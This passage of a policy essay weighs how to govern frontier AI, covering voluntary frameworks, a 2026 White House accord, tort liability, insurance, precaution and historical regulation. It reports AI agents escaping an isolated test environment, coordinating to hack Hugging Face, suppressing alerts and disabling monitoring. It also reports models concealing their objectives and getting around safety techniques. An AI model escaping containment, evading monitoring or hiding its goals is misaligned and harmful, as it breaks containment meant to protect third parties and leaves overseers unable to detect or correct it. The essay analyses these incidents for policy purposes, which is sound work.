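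Bad faith alone does not explain these changes. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, as in the race models, and a company that announces a change of policy is behaving better than one that quietly ignores the old policy. But the original guarantee was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, which was foreseeable in 2023. If a company can rewrite its framework when it becomes a disadvantage, outsiders can learn from it what the company currently intends, but they have much less reason to believe that the company will still intend it when the next model is ready.

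### The break-in and the accord

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them. About 700 had joined the attack, METR found. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before the first such break-ins.

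If that report is accurate, people inside OpenAI foresaw the problem and could not get anyone to act. An INPO inspector in the same position could have gone to the board, the insurers or the NRC. The first outside authority to seek a penalty against OpenAI was the state of California, which sued in November, four months after the break-in.

By then the federal government had chosen self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out its four layers:

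1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the faults it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

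This design is sensible and close to how banks control financial risk. If the second and fourth layers had been working at OpenAI, the reported warnings might have reached someone with the power to stop the tests. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He might still punish a company informally, for instance by withholding government contracts, but that would depend on his mood, and he could also punish a careful company that had annoyed him. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

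The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors also covers the internal teams. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has to define what passing an audit requires. Responsible Care's certifiers had a similar problem, since they could confirm that a firm had a system for reducing pollution without requiring it to pollute less.

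Another federal arrangement is a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of 2 June, but its terms are not public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to the confidentiality and asked the president to publish them. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell when a company breaks its promise.

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. In its next review, on 20 October, METR wrote that its best guess was to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.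 After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR material that made the company look worse, but the substance of the review is worrying. If limited ability is the main thing keeping the models safe, they will become less safe as Anthropic improves them, and its business is to improve them. METR can publish its doubts, but it has no support from a regulator that could make Anthropic wait until they are resolved.

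### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's defence of voluntary action, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is stronger than the claim that companies can be trusted. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes how a careful company can use the market to change its rivals. Amodei uses the term for this process, not for hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The company publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them. It also attracts researchers who care about safety, and when they accept a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure.

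If a company loses talented staff when it breaks a promise, the promise needs no regulator to enforce it. Able AI researchers are scarce, and OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that they could overturn a board's decision in five days. However, they used that power to bring back the chief executive, which also restored the value of their shares. Companies competing for talent have reason to offer whatever talented people want, and safety is only part of that.

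The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account, since two rivals published their own within nine months of Anthropic's. But governments were also pressing for such documents at the time, and Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The later loosening of the frameworks also fits a race in which companies follow one another, but toward lower standards. OpenAI's framework explicitly allowed it to lower its standards if a rival did.

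Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. But his claim depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, in which rivals might have been more careless but also slower. The safety practices that rivals copied are evidence about how careless they would have been, but not about how fast they would have moved.

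Anthropic's recent actions are the strongest evidence on his side. It has begun working with the evaluators it offered employee-level access, although no law required it to. It has also delayed a training run until January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

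The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay gains only two or three days, because research continues while the big training run waits and much of the progress comes from research. The shorter wait of 14 days would gain more time if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects. Lifland reports a median forecast that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. The benefit of spending six weeks closing a serious security hole could far exceed that of a three-day delay. Even so, the delay shows that Anthropic will accept a small sacrifice, and the dispute is about whether it would accept large ones.

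Amodei himself does not think voluntary action is enough, and wants government to be able to block dangerous models. Lifland sees many problems with giving officials that power, but prefers it to "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits". They therefore disagree with a supporter of pure self-regulation, such as Sacks, about what companies will do when restraint is expensive and no law requires it.

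Future events could settle some of this. The case for the race to the top would be much stronger if OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI gave outsiders the same access that Anthropic has given them, which the accord does not require, and did so before any law was close to passing. It would also be much stronger if an evaluator published a damaging finding and kept full access afterwards, or if a company held back a finished model for several months on an evaluator's advice while a rival overtook it. Steps that require little sacrifice, such as publishing another framework, would show little, because a careless company could take them too.

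The defence would be weaker if a company loosened a limit shortly before its model reached it, or narrowed an evaluator's access after a critical report. It would also be weaker if Anthropic started its training run in January with the security work unfinished because a competitor had moved ahead. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January and faces no consequences, the accord will have failed its easiest test.

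Even these signs would be harder to interpret than the chemical industry's record. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law required both to report the same emissions in the same form. AI companies have no comparable register of near misses, and nearly all the leading American developers have signed the accord, leaving few non-members for comparison.

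## Why waiting for the harm may not work

The ordinary remedy for a dangerous invention is to investigate its accidents and make whoever was at fault pay the victims. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. Early in 1954, two Comets broke apart over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until it split, and learned that repeated flights had fatigued the metal around openings in the cabin. Designers of later jets knew to guard against this fatigue.

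When courts make builders pay for harm after it happens, builders learn about dangers that nobody foresaw, and the prospect of paying also gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. If a product has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that would cost its maker $50 million in damages, the expected cost is $5 million, so the maker will pay $3 million for a precaution that prevents the accident. This works even if no official understands the product. Advocates of earlier intervention therefore have to explain why courts would not be enough for AI.

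### No plaintiff, no money and no second trial

After an extinction there would be nobody to sue and no judge to hear the case. Damages deter only builders who expect to have to pay them, so the threat of damages gives builders no reason to guard against extinction, even today, while the courts are working normally.

When a disaster leaves survivors, whoever caused it may be unable to compensate them fully. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on safety.

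A firm worth $1 trillion would be in the same position if its AI killed a million people. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the damages would be $10 trillion. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of a million deaths and points out that a bankrupt company has no financial reason to care about further harm. A precaution that cut the deaths to 200,000 would save lives worth $8 trillion, but it would be worth nothing to the firm's shareholders, who would lose everything either way.

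A firm's incentive to take care depends partly on the legal standard. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the $10 trillion accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and an $8 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society. Under strict liability it saves the firm half a per cent of the $1 trillion it has to lose, or $5 billion, so the firm does not buy it. Under negligence, if courts count the precaution as reasonable care, it frees the firm from liability and saves it $10 billion, so the firm buys it. Shavell proves the general point that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care. But the court has to know what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the makers themselves are unsure how their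 system works. Weil prefers strict liability, the rule for people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite.

Nobody would be left to learn from a harm that caused human extinction, either. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Its programmers could not train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that scored as a win but destroyed the country.

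### Machines faster than their critics

Wiener thought that machines could escape correction well before they became more intelligent than people. He cited a checkers program that could beat its author after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but if understanding takes longer than the machine's task, criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the body sends the brain no information about its position. Similarly, people may have a working switch but not find out in time that they ought to use it.

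Speed alone does not make a machine dangerous, though. A checkers program can play faster than anyone can follow without doing lasting damage. OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only days afterwards, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Wiener feared this kind of delay, but both companies survived and OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards. His argument supports acting early only if a machine could do permanent harm before people discover what it has done.

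Engineers might hope to prevent that with a fail-safe device, which puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong. For example, a lift's brakes grip the rails if the cable snaps. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener objected that such devices protect only against dangers people have already recognised. Some safeguards are more general. The thick building around a nuclear reactor can contain radioactive material even from accidents nobody foresaw. OpenAI's isolated test environment was supposed to contain its AI agents in a similar way, but they got out. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they then entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

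David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a wider problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change because people have built jobs, habits and other technologies around it. A government in 1900 could easily have restricted cars, but it would have struggled to foresee suburbs where daily life depends on them. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised societies to keep alternatives available and to prefer technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, a new AI model that fails visibly and can be withdrawn in an afternoon is preferable to one whose faults stay hidden while hospitals and armies come to depend on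 it.

Societies do sometimes correct a technology late. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. The correction worked partly because the damage built up slowly and industry could find substitutes. The other half of the dilemma, that harm is hard to foresee early, also fits AI imperfectly, because people have been describing a loss of control since Butler, though they disagree about how likely it is.

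### Giving the worse forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when some forecasts of a technology's effects are good and others are catastrophic, people should give more weight to the catastrophic ones. He observed that evolution proceeds in small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas technology takes giant steps and gathers momentum that leaves little time for correction. He also thought that people may gamble with their own lives but have no right to risk humanity's existence. He would allow a desperate gamble to avert the worst evil but not to achieve the greatest good, because people can live without that good.

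Jonas's rule might also favour building advanced AI, because it makes an exception for averting the worst evil, and somebody can always forecast that humanity will die in a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped. The rule needs a test of which forecasts are credible enough to count, but Jonas gives no minimum probability.

Governments have adopted a milder idea, the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which they accepted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners set out a strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The weak form would let a government require AI safety tests before anyone had proved that the danger was real. The strong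 form could forbid a company to train a model until the company had proved that the model would not escape control.

Few people object to the weak form, but it does not settle how much to give up to avoid a possible harm. The strong form does, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids everything. If a regulator approves a new drug, the side effects may kill some patients. If the regulator holds it back for more tests, others may die of the disease. Both choices threaten harm, so a strict burden of proof rules out both. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the dangers of something new and overlook the dangers of going without it.

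Sunstein is right about the strict version, but he defends a narrower one. He wants governments to guard against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, as long as they count the cost of the precautions and don't create comparable dangers by taking them. Under that principle, governments can distinguish between releasing an AI system and holding it back. Many people may die if a society wrongly delays a good system, but the survivors can reverse that decision, while nobody could reverse the release of a fatal one.

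### Safety learned by trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best general case against acting early in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their errors. If they must guarantee against error before trying anything, they don't learn, and society loses safety benefits that nobody could have predicted. The same thing often both harms and protects, as when a vaccine injures a few people and saves thousands. Wildavsky favored preventing dangers that are likely and well understood, but he preferred to meet unknown ones with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, which wealth and new technology increase.

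AI gives his argument some support. Researchers have learned a good deal about how models deceive their testers by studying models that companies had already built. If governments had stopped the field in 2018, they would have had far less to study.

But trial and error requires mistakes that people can notice and survive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". If a more capable model hides its errors better, a long run of apparently successful trials is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Wildavsky's method works best with many small trials, but a small model may be a poor guide to a large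 one if only the large one can hide anything.

Other critics emphasise what people lose by waiting. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that a society which plans around worst cases will never enjoy the best ones. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He believes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by one year would mean millions more deaths. But people don't generally call a year of drug trials murder, because the trials may show that the drug kills people. Whether a delay is right depends on how many people would die because of it and how much people would learn from it.

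### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose a company has finished an AI system that will probably save 2 million lives a year through better medicine, but will kill all 8 billion people if it has a hidden fault. The company can release it now or study it for a year first. If the system has the fault, the study has a 50% chance of finding it. The study never finds a fault in a safe system. If it finds nothing, the company releases the system. The table gives the expected deaths that a perfectly informed company would have avoided.

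| | The system is safe | The system is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 8 billion |
| Study for a year, then decide | 2 million | 4 billion |

Let *p* be the probability that the system is fatal. The expected number of deaths, in millions, is 8,000*p* if the company releases the system now and 2(1 − *p*) + 4,000*p* if it waits to study it. The two are equal when *p* is 2/4,002, or about 1 in 2,000. The company should wait if the risk is higher than that, and otherwise release the system at once. At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 80 million with immediate release and 42 million with waiting.

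The answer changes a good deal if the delay is more expensive or the study is less informative. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so that is roughly the most that a year's delay could cost. The company should wait only if the risk of extinction is above these levels:

| Lives lost by a year's delay | Study exposes 50% of fatal systems | Study exposes 10% | Study exposes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
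| 2 million | 0.05% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 60 million | 1.5% | 7.0% | 43% |

Andreessen's position is reasonable in the bottom right corner, where AI would abolish death and a year of research would find almost nothing. A pause without any research would be even worse, since it would lead to deaths without preventing any. In the top left corner, even someone who thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely should wait.

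The calculation justifies waiting only for a limited time. If the initial risk is 1 per cent and the study finds nothing, the risk falls to about half a per cent, which is still high enough to justify another year. If each new study is as good as the last and independent of it, the company should release the system after five clean results, when the risk is about 0.03 per cent. By then, if the system was safe all along, the delay has led to 10 million deaths.

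False alarms strengthen the case for earlier release. If the study wrongly found one in ten safe systems unsafe, and each mistake delayed the benefits by 20 more years, the threshold in the first example would triple to 0.15 per cent. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent their lives as well. The calculation also leaves out rivals, who might release a similar system during the year.

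### Making builders pay earlier

Some lawyers think they can fix liability law instead of replacing it. The worst harms are beyond compensation, so the builder has to pay for the risk before they happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes doing this with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the risk of that catastrophe.

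Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm would be $100 trillion and the expected harm is $10 billion. If the same fault has a 1 in 10 chance of first causing a near miss, a punitive award of $100 billion for the near miss would make the developer bear the full expected cost. But if the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 200, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than a firm worth $1 trillion could pay. Such a firm could not pay the required award whenever the chance of a near miss is below 1 per cent. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with a warning.

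The scheme might also make warnings rarer, because a developer could train its models to avoid embarrassing minor offences without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and answers that the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court would then have to estimate that effect as well as the size of the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be erratic. He doubts that the award would make developers more careful, since they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. He adds that suitable near misses may be hard to identify and that the awards may be unconstitutional.

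Even an ordinary claim for a small harm can be hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Developers, application makers, the businesses that deploy those applications, and users may all share responsibility.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law required $500,000 of cover, the premium would be $5,000. If the insurer can see the customer's precautions, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium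 by $500, whereas without insurance it would reduce the person's expected payment by only $100. If the insurer cannot see the precautions, they do not affect the premium, and insurance makes people less careful.

The nearest comparable business is insurance against cyberattacks. That market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Semafor reports that Anthropic is already having to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds.

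Nuclear power is a more hopeful precedent, since insurers helped make operators accept strict inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends similar rules for AI, under which developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 billion or $50 trillion. It would also charge nothing to cover extinction, because it would never have to pay that claim. Private insurance can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only if precautions against smaller accidents also happen to help prevent extinction.

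Trout's remedy is to make the government the insurer. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, in proportion to the run's danger. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would have a motive to understate the danger of their own models, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would fund safety research.

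Trout admits that a government could not pay for an extinction either. This matters less in his scheme than it would for a private insurer, because AI builders would pay the fee before a training run, and it could influence their decisions even if nobody survived to be compensated. The fee is a Pigouvian tax on danger, and setting it requires good estimates of small probabilities for which experts have almost no record of past cases. The US government set its fees for nuclear plants much more crudely. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully.

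Weil still thinks liability should be the main way of governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers three writers who gave liability a supporting role until proper regulation arrives. His case is good for harms that leave survivors and usually give a warning, because liability makes developers use what they know about their own systems. But his critics are right that something has to restrain the developer before a disaster that comes without warning.

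### The suits of November 2026

Two lawsuits are now testing how early courts in the United States will act. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta accuses the company of deceiving people about its safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on what went wrong.

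This is close to what Weil recommends, because a relatively small harm has led to a case about much larger ones. Taking away profits could also deter more than compensation would, because the sum depends on what OpenAI gained rather than what Hugging Face lost. But California could sue only because there was a break-in, and because OpenAI discovered and announced it. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Companies that look less carefully, or publish less, would leave a prosecutor with less evidence.

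Four days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations had asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. Their evidence includes incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and say that independent experts support such warnings.

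The groups want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, so it does not matter whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe. An injunction can also come before the harm. But the judge would lose the main advantage of the ordinary remedy, being able to wait and see what happened. A single state court would have to estimate the danger of models that do not exist yet, weigh it against the benefits of building them, and decide what evidence of safety would let the companies start again.

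## Inspection and prior approval

A judge ruling on a dangerous technology before it does harm must work out from scratch what counts as safe. A legislature can set the standard in advance, then send inspectors to check each machine or require builders to prove their machines are safe before selling them. American federal safety regulation began with steamboats.

### Boilers on the western rivers

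Steamboat boilers tended to burst when the boat was at or near a dock. To save time, the crew kept the fire going while passengers boarded, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the bare metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that about 3,270 Americans died in boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water turned into hydrogen and exploded. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory.

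Congress passed a law only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people. The act required an inspection every six months but did not say what inspectors should look for. The inspectors lived on the $5 the boat's owner paid per visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Honest inspectors could do little better, because nobody can tell by looking at a boiler whether it will burst. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing.

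The 1852 act required inspectors to test each boiler properly once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its normal working level, which the act capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler splits and leaks during the test instead of exploding. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time and also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew could not tamper with it.

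The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented this as a failure of the free market. In his account, the public, with the help of scientists, gradually stopped believing that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. The death toll seems to support him. According to Langlois and colleagues, 4 explosions killed 30 people on the western rivers in 1825, and 16 killed 256 in 1850.

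But traffic had grown more than thirtyfold. Langlois and colleagues divided the explosions by the miles that passengers and crew travelled, and found that the rate had fallen by 88 per cent between those two years. Boilermakers had replaced brittle cast iron with wrought iron, and boats had begun to carry a separate pump that kept working at the dock. By 1851 boilers killed 0.08 people per million person-miles, while American cars in the mid-1940s killed 0.11 per million vehicle-miles, though the units differ and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and collisions with sunken trees.

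To separate the laws' effects from this trend, they ran a regression on the explosion rate from 1825 to 1860, controlling for time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, the rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict. They also projected the rates forward from the earlier pattern, as if the act had never passed. Multiplying these projected rates by the traffic gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, whereas 47 occurred.

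So Burke was wrong that safety had not been improving, but right that the second law worked. The projection implies that without the act, the rivers would still have been more dangerous in 1860 than they actually were in 1853. The new pumps, which spread just before the act, may deserve some of the credit. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, but their regression cannot test this, because the government published 10,000 copies of a report on boiler explosions in 1849, only three years before the act. The contrast between the two laws is clearer, since inspection had no measurable effect until inspectors had a test to apply and were no longer paid by the owners.

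### From punishing harm to demanding proof

Drug regulation eventually went further than the steamboat acts by requiring companies to provide evidence about each new product before selling it. A 1906 law had let federal officials act against impure or mislabelled medicines, but only after those medicines were on the market.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically similar to antifreeze. No law required a toxicity test, and the company checked only the flavour and appearance. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill paid a fine of $26,100.

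The following year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling. A 1962 law instead kept a new drug off the market until the FDA approved it, and also required companies to show through controlled trials that the drug worked.

Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. But thalidomide is awkward evidence for that law, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 rules by repeatedly asking its distributor for better data.

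In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the stricter law. American companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A statistical model he fitted to the earlier years predicted no such fall. He concluded that patients lost far more from the absence of useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

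One reply was that something besides the law was making new drugs harder to find. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the law is responsible for a twofold fall. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

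The FDA's defenders also argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on old ones, and that important new drugs kept appearing at about the same rate. Peltzman judged the value of drugs largely by what people bought, which assumes that doctors and patients can soon tell what works, but often they couldn't. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

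Peltzman's critics reduced his estimate of the harm the law did, but they didn't show that it did none. The harm from prior approval is also easy to overlook, because patients who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed don't know that it could have saved them. The harm from delaying an AI system would be easy to overlook for the same reason.

### How approval of an AI model could work

Officials could not examine every piece of software, so an approval scheme needs a rule for deciding what to review. Most proposals would base it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before it starts. LawAI calls this an excellent first filter and recommends adding tests of what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. To spare small companies the burden,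 the framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train this year would take about 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year. The rules might then no longer cover it, though its abilities would be the same. Anthropic's framework therefore has an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

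Next, either the government or private evaluators must test the model. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models. Companies might choose private evaluators for their leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing, and more independent.

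Testers use different measures for different dangers. To see whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they can give a laboratory planning task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. For hacking, they can put the model in an isolated network and count the machines it breaks into. Loss of control is harder to test for. Testers can give a model the chance to switch off its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere, but a model that does neither in a test might still do so in real use. Anthropic's framework covers these three dangers and a fourth, the automation of research that could make them worse.

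After that, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the law has to set out what happens if nobody decides in time. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a scheme in which CAISI must test every model before release but cannot block one, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. This is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA refuse a drug. If an agency can test 10 models a year and companies finish 25, the other 15 will reach the public untested if there is a deadline, or add to a growing queue if there isn't. The size of the agency's staff may therefore matter as much as its legal powers.

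The US government has already restricted AI models without such a scheme. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* objects that officials neither published nor explained the concerns they acted on, and argues that this is worse than the red tape of drug approval. Under a proper scheme, developers would know the standard in advance and could challenge a refusal, though officials could still make bad decisions.

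Oversight has to continue after approval, because users discover abilities that testers missed, and developers keep changing their models. Inspectors retested boilers every year for a similar reason. A scheme therefore needs rules for reporting accidents, a list of changes that require a new test, and the power to withdraw a model from use.

### State laws and Anthropic's proposals

No American state requires AI developers to get prior approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, described SB 53 as a move from liability towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an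 incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

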